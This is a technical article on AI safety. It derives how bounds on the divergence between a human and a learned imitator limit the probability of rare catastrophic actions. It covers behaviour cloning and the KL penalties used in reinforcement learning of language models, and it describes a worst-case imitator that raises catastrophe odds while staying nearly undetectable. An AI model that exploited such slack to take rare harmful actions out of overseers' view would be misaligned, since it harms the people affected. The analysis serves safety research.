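# From divergence bounds on a human imitator to the probability of rare catastrophic actions

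## The question: how likely is an imitator to do what a human almost never does?

An imitator is an artificial system that learns to act as a human would in the same situation. Examples include a driving system that copies a human driver and a language model in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict human-written text. No imitator matches its human exactly, and researchers usually express the remaining gap as a divergence, a single number that is zero when the two behave identically and grows as their behaviour differs more. A small divergence means that the imitator resembles the human overall, which is enough for most purposes. But we can infer much less from it about how often the imitator will do things a human would almost never do, such as deleting a hospital's records or helping a stranger make a nerve agent. If a human would do such a thing once in a billion occasions,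 how often might a close imitator do it? The answer depends partly on the size of the divergence, but far more on which measure of divergence is used.

### Basic vocabulary

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. Let Q be the human's distribution and P the imitator's, both in the same situation. An event is any set of outcomes, and the catastrophic event A is the set that everyone wants to avoid. Its probability is q = Q(A) for the human and p = P(A) for the imitator. The question is how large p can be when q is close to zero.

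An outcome may be a single action, such as the next word of a reply, or a whole trajectory, meaning a course of action together with everything the system observes along the way. Trajectories usually matter more, because a catastrophe can take many steps, none alarming by itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines an event as a set of life histories, for example all those after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Trajectories are also the natural object of imitation theory. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates the result that, in a worst-case sense, imitating an expert is essentially equivalent to learning the expert's distribution over trajectories.

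The likelihood ratio of an outcome x is P(x)/Q(x), the imitator's probability divided by the human's. A divergence condenses all these ratios into one number. Many of the common ones have the form

D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and f is a convex function (its graph never bends downward) with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = |r − 1|/2 gives total variation, the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from imitator to human, which is the average log likelihood ratio over outcomes that the imitator produces. The Rényi divergences take the logarithm of a similar sum and carry an order α; above 1, a higher order puts more weight on large ratios. As α rises to 1 they approach KL, and they also approach it as α falls to 1, provided that the divergence is finite at some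 order above 1. At infinite order they reach the max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio. Natural logarithms give divergences in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Direction matters too: exchanging P and Q generally changes the number.

### Why small probabilities need separate treatment

Much of the theory of imitation measures success by expected loss, with a fixed limit on how bad any outcome can be. By this measure, an extra percentage point of probability on a given bad outcome adds the same expected loss whatever the starting probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, object that a rise from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. Both rises are about one percentage point, but the first doubles the event's probability and the second multiplies it by ten million.

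They reason that an event's rarity under human control is evidence of how harmful it is. People keep the probability of most devastating events well below 1%, so an event that a careful human causes once in a billion occasions may be rare because it is terrible, and nobody can assume a low limit on the damage. This fits a more general point that Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) make in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, that relative rather than absolute errors usually matter for rare events. An error of 0.001 in an estimate of q is very small when q is 0.3 but makes the estimate useless when q is 10⁻⁹.

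Evaluations are usually too small to measure a very low p directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If p = 10⁻⁹, a thousand tests would produce 0.000001 catastrophes on average, and a 95% chance of seeing even one would take about three billion tests. They instead extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small test set, and show that this works across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, but going from a thousand tests to a billion uses spans six.

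In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) address the same loss of resolution differently. They break a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching a worse level of behaviour given the level before, and estimate the factors in turn. This needs far fewer samples. However, the resulting probability applies to an artificial distribution of prompts that the method constructs, and the researchers warn against reading it as a rate in deployment. Both methods produce useful estimates, but neither gives a guarantee. The obvious candidate for proving a limit on p is a bound on the divergence between imitator and human.

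### Grouping all outcomes into two

A divergence bound applies to the full distributions, which may cover a huge number of courses of action. To get a statement about A alone, we can sort the outcomes into two groups, "A happens" and "A does not happen". The human's distribution then reduces to (q, 1 − q) and the imitator's to (p, 1 − p).

Grouping throws information away, and it can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state it for every divergence of the form above, and van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove it for Rényi divergences of every order from zero to infinity. The consequence is

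q · f(p/q) + (1 − q) · f((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D(P‖Q).

The proof averages the likelihood ratios of the outcomes in A, weighting each outcome by the human's probability of it. This average is p/q. Since f is convex, the average of f over the separate ratios is at least f(p/q) by Jensen's inequality, so the outcomes in A contribute at least q · f(p/q) to the divergence. The same argument for the outcomes outside A gives the other term.

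For KL from imitator to human, the left-hand side becomes p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which depends on the original distributions only through p and q. Given q and an upper limit on the divergence, we can then find the largest p that satisfies the inequality. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives such limits on p for many divergences with this one step.

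For example, a clerk who receives a file can answer it, query it, delete it or forward it to a stranger, and A groups the last two actions together. The probabilities are unrealistically large to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Human | Imitator | Worst-case imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.444 |
| Query | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.356 |
| Delete | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Forward to a stranger | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
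| Probability of A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL to human, four outcomes (nats) | 0 | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| KL to human, two outcomes (nats) | 0 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

For the imitator in the middle column, grouping lowers the KL divergence from 0.095 to 0.044 nats. The reduction comes from ignoring differences within the groups, mainly the imitator's tendency to forward files rather than delete them, which doesn't affect the total probability of A.

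### The worst-case imitator

Although grouping discards information, no argument can give a smaller upper bound on p than the two-outcome inequality does without further information. The last column of the table shows why.

We can construct an imitator that causes the catastrophe with a chosen probability p by reweighting the human's distribution. We multiply the probability of every outcome in A by p/q, and the probability of every other outcome by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The new probabilities add up to p + (1 − p) = 1, so this is a valid imitator. Only the total probability of A changes. Given that A happens, or given that it doesn't, the imitator's behaviour has exactly the same distribution as the human's.

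The likelihood ratio is now constant within each group, so Jensen's inequality becomes an equality in both groups and the full divergence equals the two-outcome divergence. The same argument holds for the Rényi family. So for every p that the two-outcome inequality allows, some imitator stays within the divergence limit and causes A with probability p. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by optimising over all test functions that depend only on whether the event happened. The optimum is exactly the two-outcome divergence.

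Such an imitator would be hard to detect from its ordinary behaviour. If q is 10⁻⁹ and p is 10⁻⁴, each harmless outcome loses one part in ten thousand of its probability, which is too small a change to find with any realistic amount of observation. There is no particular reason for ordinary training errors to concentrate in A, so a typical imitator may be much safer than the worst case. But a divergence bound alone cannot distinguish the two. A tighter limit requires more information, such as how the imitator's errors are spread over outcomes.

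### A running example

Using the same numbers throughout makes the different divergences comparable. Suppose q = 10⁻⁹, the imitator's divergence from the human is at most 0.01, and people use the system 10⁹ times, which is a day's traffic or less at the volumes Jones and colleagues describe. In the imitator's place, the human would cause one catastrophe on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63% if the uses are independent. An imitator with p = 10⁻⁶ would cause a thousand on average, and one with p = 1% would cause ten million.

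Consider an imitator that always causes A but otherwise causes it the way the human does. van Erven and Harremoës show that its Rényi divergence from the human is −ln q at every order, including KL. Here that is 20.7 nats, about 2,000 times the budget. A budget of 0.01 therefore rules out an imitator that always causes A, but we still need to find how far below 1 it pushes p.

The budget applies to each use separately. Rényi divergences add up over independent uses, so if the same 0.01 nats were spread over all billion uses, each would get only 10⁻¹¹ nats. Divergence also adds up within a single use. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that, for a system that picks one action after another, the KL divergence over the whole course of action is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A budget of 0.01 nats for a thousand-step use therefore allows an average of 0.00001 nats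 per step.

A bound of 0.01 is also harder to reach in some divergences than in others. The imitator in the middle column of the table differs from the clerk by 0.11 in total variation, 0.095 nats in KL, 0.27 nats in Rényi divergence of order 2 and 1.32 nats in max-divergence. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so an imitator within 0.01 at order 2 is also within 0.01 in KL. The converse can fail, and van Erven and Harremoës give a pair of distributions with finite KL and infinite divergence at every order above 1. By Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least twice the square of total variation, so a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation of 0.07. (Van Erven and Harremoës define total variation as double the usual quantity, which changes the constant.) A total variation of 0.01 is compatible with infinite KL, since the imitator may put its extra 1% on something the human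 never does. Holding the budget at 0.01 throughout shows how p responds to each type of bound, but not how much data or engineering each one would take to achieve.

### Two assumptions

Everything above assumes that q is near zero. A perfect copy of a human who is careless about A is just as careless. It has p = q, so with q = 10⁻³ it would cause a million catastrophes in the running example without diverging from the human at all. The human need not be trustworthy in general. Cohen and colleagues require only that the humans in their 2024 analysis avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Even this requirement is stronger than it looks, because q is the human's probability in the situations the imitator will actually meet, which may include some where nobody has ever watched a human act.

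The second assumption is that the imitator and the human act in the same environment. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of the actions and the probabilities of the world's responses. If the world responds to a given action in the same way whoever took it, the response probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues makes this a formal condition and calls such an environment fair. Real environments may violate it. People who know they are dealing with a machine may try manipulations that they would never try on a human clerk, so the imitator faces histories that the human would rarely have encountered. A bound on how differently the two respond to the same history does not cover this change in which histories occur.

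## Total variation and Hellinger distance: an additive guarantee

Total variation gives the most direct limit on p. Besides being the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any event, it equals half the sum of the gaps for single outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The event with the largest gap consists of exactly the outcomes that are more probable under the imitator than under the human. The imitator's total gain on those outcomes equals its total loss on the others, so half the sum of absolute differences counts the gap once. The gap for the catastrophic event A can be no larger than this, and therefore

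p ≤ q + TV.

No better bound is possible from total variation alone. The reweighted imitator of the previous section, with the probability of A set to q + δ, is at a total variation distance of exactly δ from the human. If q = 0, reweighting cannot raise the probability of A, but an imitator that copies the human with probability 1 − δ and causes A with probability δ is also at distance δ.

In the running example, p can be as high as 0.010000001, which means about ten million expected catastrophes in a billion uses, compared with one for the human. Imitating a more careful human would barely lower this bound. If q were 10⁻¹³, the human would probably cause no catastrophes in a billion uses, but the bound would still allow an expected ten million.

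### Why bounded losses are different

For most purposes an additive guarantee is good enough. Suppose that every course of action has a loss ℓ between 0 and L. The expected loss is the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to L, of the probability that ℓ exceeds t. For each threshold, "the loss exceeds t" is an event, so its probability differs between imitator and human by at most TV. Integrating over the thresholds gives

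expected loss of imitator − expected loss of human ≤ L · TV.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the matching equality for environments where the current state contains the full history. The imitator's largest possible shortfall against the human, over all reward functions whose total lies between 0 and 1, is exactly the total variation. So someone who knows only the range of the total reward has no reason to use a different measure.

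If the worst mistake that the clerk in the previous section can make with a file costs $100, a total variation of 0.01 adds at most $1 to the expected cost of each file, which an office might well accept.

Now suppose that one course of action costs a billion dollars and the human takes it once in a billion files. The human's expected cost from it is $1 per file, while the worst-case imitator's is $10 million. The inequality above still holds, but L is now a billion dollars, so the permitted difference is $10 million. Reducing that difference back to $1 would require a total variation of 10⁻⁹.

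Because people take more care as the stakes rise, the human's expected damage, qL, may stay modest. The bound permits the imitator an expected damage of (q + TV) · L, and the TV · L part grows in proportion to L because TV does not fall as the stakes rise. Capping the loss at $100 in the analysis would give a reassuring figure, but only by counting a disaster as a $100 loss.

### Squared Hellinger distance

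Recent theory of imitation mostly uses the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Like total variation, it is symmetric, so the question of direction doesn't arise. It has the general form given earlier, with f(r) = 1 − √r, and the data-processing inequality that Gerchinovitz and colleagues state therefore applies. Grouping outcomes by whether A happens gives

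√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≥ 1 − H².

If the human never causes A, the first term vanishes, and squaring what remains gives

p ≤ 1 − (1 − H²)² = 2H² − H⁴,

or slightly less than 2H². With H² = 0.01, p can reach 0.0199. This is another additive floor, and about twice as high as the one for total variation at the same budget.

For q above zero, a convenient form follows from the second definition. The two-outcome version of the sum contains the term (√p − √q)², which cannot exceed 2H². Hence √p ≤ √q + √2·H, or

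p ≤ q + 2√2·H·√q + 2H².

The middle term shrinks as the event becomes rarer, so Hellinger distance allows a smaller increase in probability for rarer events. If the squared distance is 0.01, an event's probability can rise from 40% to 54%, but an event that the human never causes can reach only 2%. Once q is far below H², the constant 2H² dominates, and lowering q further barely changes the limit. At q = 10⁻⁹ the exact limit is 0.0199, the same to three significant figures as at q = 0.

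Applying this bound directly gives a tighter limit on p than converting to total variation first. For example, a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 allows a total variation of up to 0.141, so converting first would give a limit about seven times as high.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

A third measure in this group compares both distributions with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

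M assigns every outcome at least half the probability that P does, so the log likelihood ratio of P to M never exceeds ln 2. The same is true of Q. The JS divergence is therefore at most ln 2, even when the imitator does things that the human never does, which would make the KL divergence from imitator to human infinite. When q = 0, the two-outcome inequality implies p ≤ 2·JS/ln 2, or about 2.9 times the JS divergence.

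*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced a training method based on this measure. A classifier learns to tell the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, while the imitator learns to make the two indistinguishable. If the classifier is ideal, and ignoring an optional term that rewards randomness, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the frequencies with which the imitator and the expert take each action in each state. (The paper omits the two factors of ½, so its values are twice those used here.) A small value therefore limits the frequency of a single bad action in a given state, but doesn't directly limit the probability of an event that depends on a whole sequence of steps. The experiments compared average performance on nine simulated control tasks, which gives little evidence about rare events.

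The table gives the largest p that each measure permits at a budget of 0.01.

| Human's probability q | TV = 0.01 | H² = 0.01 | JS = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.410 | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0101 | 0.0228 | 0.0294 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0100 | 0.0199 | 0.0286 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0199 | 0.0286 |

In all three columns, p stops falling at between 1% and 3%. This floor exists because each measure increases by only a finite amount per unit of probability that the imitator puts on something the human never does. Optimisation towards a goal that A happens to serve can push a system's probability of A all the way up to this floor.

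### What behaviour-cloning theory guarantees

The floor matters because the best general guarantees for imitation are stated in these distances. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to build an imitator, uses recordings of a human at work to train a system to predict each action from what came before. Language models learn from text this way. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies the usual version, which minimises the logarithmic loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the system assigned to the action the human took.

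Their starting point is that this procedure is maximum-likelihood estimation of the human's distribution over whole trajectories. Suppose the system chooses from a finite set Π of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), one of which is exactly the human's. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − γ,

H² ≤ ln(|Π|/γ) / n.

Foster and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ in the definition, so their bound is twice this one. They use Hellinger distance because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, which makes a comparable guarantee for KL hard to obtain.

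The formula does not depend on the length of the task. Foster and colleagues show that small errors need not compound over a long task if the same policy parameters serve at every step and the total reward has a fixed range R. Earlier analyses had suggested that errors do compound, because the imitator drifts into unfamiliar situations and makes worse errors there. For a human who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall in reward is at most 8R·H². Such a human has zero probability of departing from their own policy, so by the bottom row of the table, the imitator departs from it in at most about 2H² of trajectories. Each of those trajectories loses at most R, which gives a tighter bound of about 2R·H². When the human acts partly at random, the relevant events are more like those in the top row, and the shortfall can shrink as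 slowly as 1/√n.

Later work keeps the same measure. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses it to analyze continuous control, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a similar bound for continuous actions rounded to a finite set, with an extra term for learning how the environment responds. All of these results give good bounds on expected reward, but their upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe cannot fall below about 2·ln(|Π|/γ)/n.

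### How small the distance would have to be

If q = 10⁻⁹, total variation must be at most 10⁻⁹ to guarantee that the imitator causes A at most twice as often as the human. The same guarantee requires a squared Hellinger distance or Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most about 9 × 10⁻¹¹.

The formula of Foster and colleagues gives the number of demonstrations this would require. With a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, the logarithm in the formula is 18.4, so a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 takes about 1,800 demonstrations and one of 9 × 10⁻¹¹ takes over 200 billion. In that many demonstrations, the human would have caused the catastrophe more than 200 times. A million policies is also a tiny set by modern standards. For a network with d adjustable parameters, the logarithm becomes roughly d times a further logarithmic factor, so with a million parameters it would be in the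 millions.

Stating the guarantee directly in total variation does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, note that when a human chooses at random among k actions, the total variation between the observed frequencies and the true ones shrinks only as √(k/N) for N demonstrations. With a single situation and two actions, reaching a total variation of 10⁻⁹ would take on the order of 10¹⁸ demonstrations. Almost all of them would go toward matching the probabilities of a harmless random choice to nine decimal places, because total variation gives an error in an everyday choice the same weight as an error in the probability of A.

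Long tasks make the requirement stricter still. Rajaraman and colleagues show that if total variation averages ε per step over T steps, each with a reward of at most 1, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the human's by at most T²ε. Since the total reward can be as large as T, the shortfall is at most Tε as a fraction of the range. To keep this bound at 10⁻⁹ over a thousand steps, total variation must average at most 10⁻¹² per step.

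They also prove a lower limit on the data that any method needs when behaviour in one situation reveals nothing about behaviour in another. With S possible situations, the worst-case shortfall is at least of order S·T²/N, even if the learner can ask the human what to do as it learns. The shortfall arises because the learner has to act in situations that never came up during training, without any evidence of what the human would do. For a thousand situations and a hundred steps, reducing the shortfall to 10⁻⁹ of the range takes around 10¹⁴ demonstrations. Real systems can do much better because they generalise between situations, but then the guarantee depends on how well they generalise to situations that almost never occur.

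### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that some candidate policy matches the human exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study the more realistic case for a system copying people, in which none does. Training on the logarithmic loss can then produce a policy much further from the human than the best candidate is, and its squared distance can grow in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if the best candidate's squared distance is 10⁻⁵, the trained policy's could be around 10⁻² on a thousand-step task. They prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem in the worst case. A different estimator avoids the growth but is impractical to compute for large models. Even that estimator cannot get closer to the human than the best candidate, however much data it has.

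Mistakes in the demonstrations cause a separate problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* considers a learner that should match a careful human but sees recordings in which a small fraction of actions are slips. If the learner has only these recordings, the amount of data the paper's guarantee requires grows exponentially with the length of the task. If 1% of actions are slips and the task has a thousand steps, the requirement rises by a factor of about 24,000. The growth is only polynomial in the number of steps if the learner can act and ask the human, who still makes slips, what they would do in each situation it reaches. This guarantee is still in Hellinger distance, so the additive floor remains.

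## KL divergence from imitator to human: a logarithmic improvement

Under a bound on the KL divergence from imitator to human, the largest possible p approaches zero as q does, though extremely slowly. Under the previous three measures, it does not approach zero. The difference arises because the rarer an event is for the human, the more KL divergence it takes for the imitator to give that event a particular probability.

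Written out, this average log likelihood ratio is

K = KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence K as a measure of evidence. Suppose the imitator is acting, and an observer is trying to work out whether it is the imitator or the human. Each outcome x multiplies the odds in favour of the imitator by P(x)/Q(x), so K is the average gain in log odds per use. With K = 0.01, the observer needs about 300 independent uses to gain 3 nats on average, which would turn even odds into about 20 to 1.

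Developers often limit this kind of divergence when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. They subtract from the reward a penalty for diverging from the original model, which was trained to predict human text. (That training mainly controls the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from human to imitator.) Cohen and colleagues write that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the original policy "remain very unlikely" under such a constraint. How unlikely they remain depends on both K and q.

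### The binary-KL inequality

We can split K exactly into three parts. Given that A happens, the imitator and the human each have some distribution over the ways it can happen. Let K₁ be the KL divergence between these two distributions, and K₀ the corresponding divergence given that A doesn't happen. For an outcome in A, the likelihood ratio is p/q times the ratio of the two conditional probabilities. Taking logarithms, averaging over the imitator's outcomes and doing the same outside A gives

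K = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p·K₁ + (1 − p)·K₀.

In the clerk example, p·K₁ accounts for almost all of the 0.051 nats that grouping removed.

Since K₁ and K₀ cannot be negative, dropping them leaves the two-outcome inequality from earlier, which for KL is called the binary-KL inequality:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

Equality holds when K₁ and K₀ are both zero, as they are for the worst-case imitator. The left-hand side increases with p once p exceeds q, so each budget K sets a maximum value for p. No simple formula gives that maximum, and researchers usually replace the inequality with a looser one they can solve for p.

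### The common closed form

The usual simplification separates the terms that contain q from those that don't. The left-hand side equals

p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − h(p),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-outcome event. Entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which it reaches at p = ½. The middle term is never negative. Dropping it and replacing h(p) with ln 2 gives

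p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

This bound already depends logarithmically on q, but it is loose when K is small. If K = 0, the imitator is identical to the human and p = q, yet with q = 10⁻⁹ the formula still allows p to be as high as 3.3%. At K = 0.01 it allows 3.4%, or 34 million expected catastrophes in the running example, more than the 10 million that a total variation of 0.01 allows.

The loss comes from the entropy step. An event with a probability of 0.0008 has an entropy of about 0.0065 nats, but the derivation replaces this with ln 2, which is about a hundred times as large. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a version with ln(2 − q) in place of ln 2, but the two barely differ when q is small.

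The formula is popular because statisticians use it to prove Fano's inequality, which limits how often any method can pick the correct hypothesis out of N. In that problem, q is 1/N and K is comparable to ln N, so the extra 0.693 in the numerator matters little. But for a close imitator of a careful human, K is close to zero, so it makes up almost the whole bound.

### A sharper form for small budgets

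A bound that vanishes with K follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Write E_P[f] for the average of a function f over the imitator's outcomes and E_Q[f] for its average over the human's. For any bounded f,

ln E_Q[e^f] ≥ E_P[f] − K.

To prove the inequality, we multiply the human's probability of each outcome x by e^f(x), then divide by E_Q[e^f] so that the new probabilities add up to one. The KL divergence from the imitator to this new distribution is K − E_P[f] + ln E_Q[e^f]. Since KL divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the inequality. Atar and Merhav (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound*, state the stronger result that the left-hand side is the largest value the right-hand side can take over all possible imitators.

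Now let f equal some positive number λ on every outcome in A and zero elsewhere. Then E_P[f] = λp and E_Q[e^f] = 1 + q(e^λ − 1), so

p ≤ [K + ln(1 + q(e^λ − 1))] / λ.

This holds for every positive λ, and Liu and colleagues derive the same family of bounds from the binary-KL inequality. Choosing e^λ = 1/q gives the version with ln(2 − q). For a small budget, e^λ = K/q is a better choice. The logarithm in the numerator is then ln(1 + K − q), which is less than K, and therefore

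p ≤ 2K / ln(K/q).

This requires K > q, since otherwise λ would not be positive. In the running example it gives 0.02/ln(10⁷) ≈ 0.00124, which is 27 times lower than the common form. For q = 10⁻⁹, the common form is better once K exceeds about two-thirds of a nat.

Optimising λ instead of fixing it in advance recovers the binary-KL limit itself. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a broad class of functions f, reweighting by e^λf with the best λ produces a distribution that reaches the bound and has a KL divergence equal to the budget. For the function used here, the reweighting multiplies the odds of A by e^λ and gives the worst-case imitator again. In the running example, the best e^λ is about 795,000.

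### Exact limits on p

When p is small but much larger than q, the second term of the binary-KL inequality is close to −p. The largest p therefore satisfies, to a good approximation,

p = K / (ln(p/q) − 1).

Substituting a guess for p into the right-hand side gives a better guess. For K = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁹, a first guess of K/ln(1/q), or 0.00048, gives 0.00083 and then 0.00079, after which the first two significant digits stop changing. The table gives exact solutions for this value of K and three larger ones.

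| Human's probability q | K = 0.01 | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0082 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00079 | 0.0068 | 0.059 | 0.27 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00052 | 0.0047 | 0.043 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A KL bound of 0.01 thus allows about 790,000 expected catastrophes in a billion uses. This is about a thirteenth of what a total variation bound of 0.01 allows, but still far too many compared with the one expected from the human.

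Making the human more careful lowers the limit surprisingly little. In the first column, reducing q a millionfold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² lowers the limit by a factor of only three. To halve the limit at q = 10⁻⁹, the human would have to cause A nearly 600,000 times less often. A better proof cannot remove the logarithm, because Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the left-hand side of the binary-KL inequality is at most p ln(1/q) whenever p is at least q. A worst-case imitator that uses its whole budget therefore has p of at least K/ln(1/q), which is 0.00048 in the running example.

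Reducing K works much better, since p falls almost in proportion to it. Keeping p below 10⁻⁶ when q is 10⁻⁹ takes a budget of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats, which would still allow a thousand expected catastrophes. To guarantee that the imitator causes A at most twice as often as the human, K would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, a little less than half of q. For rarer events, the required budget shrinks in proportion to q. A KL bound can therefore keep p within a constant factor of q, but only if the budget is set for an event that rare.

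### Larger budgets

The right-hand columns of the table matter because divergence accumulates over a course of action. An average of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 5 nats after 500 steps, which allows the imitator to cause a once-in-a-billion event with probability up to 27%. After about 2,070 steps the total reaches ln(1/q), or 20.7 nats. The bound then allows an imitator that always causes A, so it no longer limits the probability of A.

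Cohen and colleagues used budgets of this size in practice. They trained language-model agents with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), measured against the model each agent started from. If that model gave an event a probability of 10⁻⁹, the agent could give it a probability of up to 52% with a budget of 10 nats, or up to 97% with 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. The binary-KL inequality supports this, because only the total limits the probability of a catastrophe that unfolds over many steps.

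The claim that unlikely outcomes remain very unlikely therefore holds only when the budget K is much smaller than ln(1/q). At 10 nats, it fails for a once-in-a-billion event, and an event that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations could become certain.

### Comparison with Pinsker's inequality

Many analyses convert a KL bound into total variation with Pinsker's inequality, K ≥ 2·TV², and so obtain

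p ≤ q + √(K/2).

For K = 0.01, the square root is 0.0707, whatever the value of q. The conversion ignores how rare the event is, so the result is again an additive guarantee. In the running example, it allows 71 million expected catastrophes, about 90 times the exact limit.

Pinsker's inequality is so loose here because it has to hold for every event, and changing a common event's probability takes much less divergence than changing a rare event's by the same amount. Raising a probability from 40% to 47% takes 0.01 nats, whereas raising one from 10⁻⁹ to 7% takes about 1.2 nats. The inequality is nearly exact for common events, as shown in the first row of the next table, which compares the limits on p for K = 0.01.

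| q | Exact | 2K/ln(K/q) | Common form | Refined Pinsker | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.470 | does not apply | 0.767 | 0.470 | 0.471 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0082 | 0.0087 | 0.102 | 0.039 | 0.072 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 | 0.0022 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.071 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00079 | 0.0012 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00052 | 0.00087 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.071 |

The refined version, which Ordentlich and Weinberger published in 2005, replaces the factor 2 with one that depends on q:

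K ≥ φ(q)·(p − q)², where φ(q) = ln((1 − q)/q) / (1 − 2q).

This factor is 2 at q = ½ and grows roughly like ln(1/q) as q falls, so the limit on p becomes about q + √(K/ln(1/q)). Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof and show that no larger factor works for every p. The refined bound still allows 22 million catastrophes in the running example. The factor must be small enough for the bound to hold at p = 1 − q, where the imitator is almost certain to cause the event. When p is small, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to p, so a bound that grows with the square of p − q falls far below it.

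The same problem arises in estimating an error rate from a sample. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) starts from a binary-KL bound on the difference between the observed and true rates. Relaxing it with Pinsker's inequality gives Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, which is much weaker than the original bound when the observed rate is close to zero. The textbook recommends solving the original inequality numerically by binary search, and the same method finds the largest p here.

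### Why an average permits a huge ratio

In the running example, the worst-case imitator is about 795,000 times as likely as the human to cause A, but its average log likelihood ratio is only 0.01. The average is small because the logarithm reduces 795,000 to 13.6, which is then weighted by the imitator's probability of causing A, 0.00079. The product is 0.0108 nats. All other outcomes are slightly less likely under the imitator than under the human and together contribute −0.0008, which brings the total to 0.01.

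If the event were ten times rarer for the human, the ratio would have to be ten times as large to keep p the same. That would raise its logarithm by only 2.3 and K by about 0.0018 nats, so the human's extra care lowers the limit very little.

The permitted ratio also grows very quickly as p falls. Rearranging the approximation above gives

p/q = e^(K/p + 1).

If the KL divergence is at most 0.01 nats, an event that the imitator causes once in a thousand uses can be about 60,000 times as likely under the imitator as under the human. For an event that the imitator causes once in ten thousand uses, the limit is about 7 × 10⁴³ times. A small average divergence therefore places almost no restriction on the ratio for any single rare outcome, and it can leave the expected harm just as unrestricted.

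### Events the human never causes

If the human has zero probability of taking a catastrophic action (q = 0) and the KL divergence K is finite, then the imitator also has zero probability of taking it (p = 0). Any outcome with P(x) > 0 and Q(x) = 0 would have an infinite likelihood ratio, which would make K infinite. This guarantee holds whether K is 0.01 nats or 20. Cohen and colleagues give it as their reason for preferring KL divergence to total variation.

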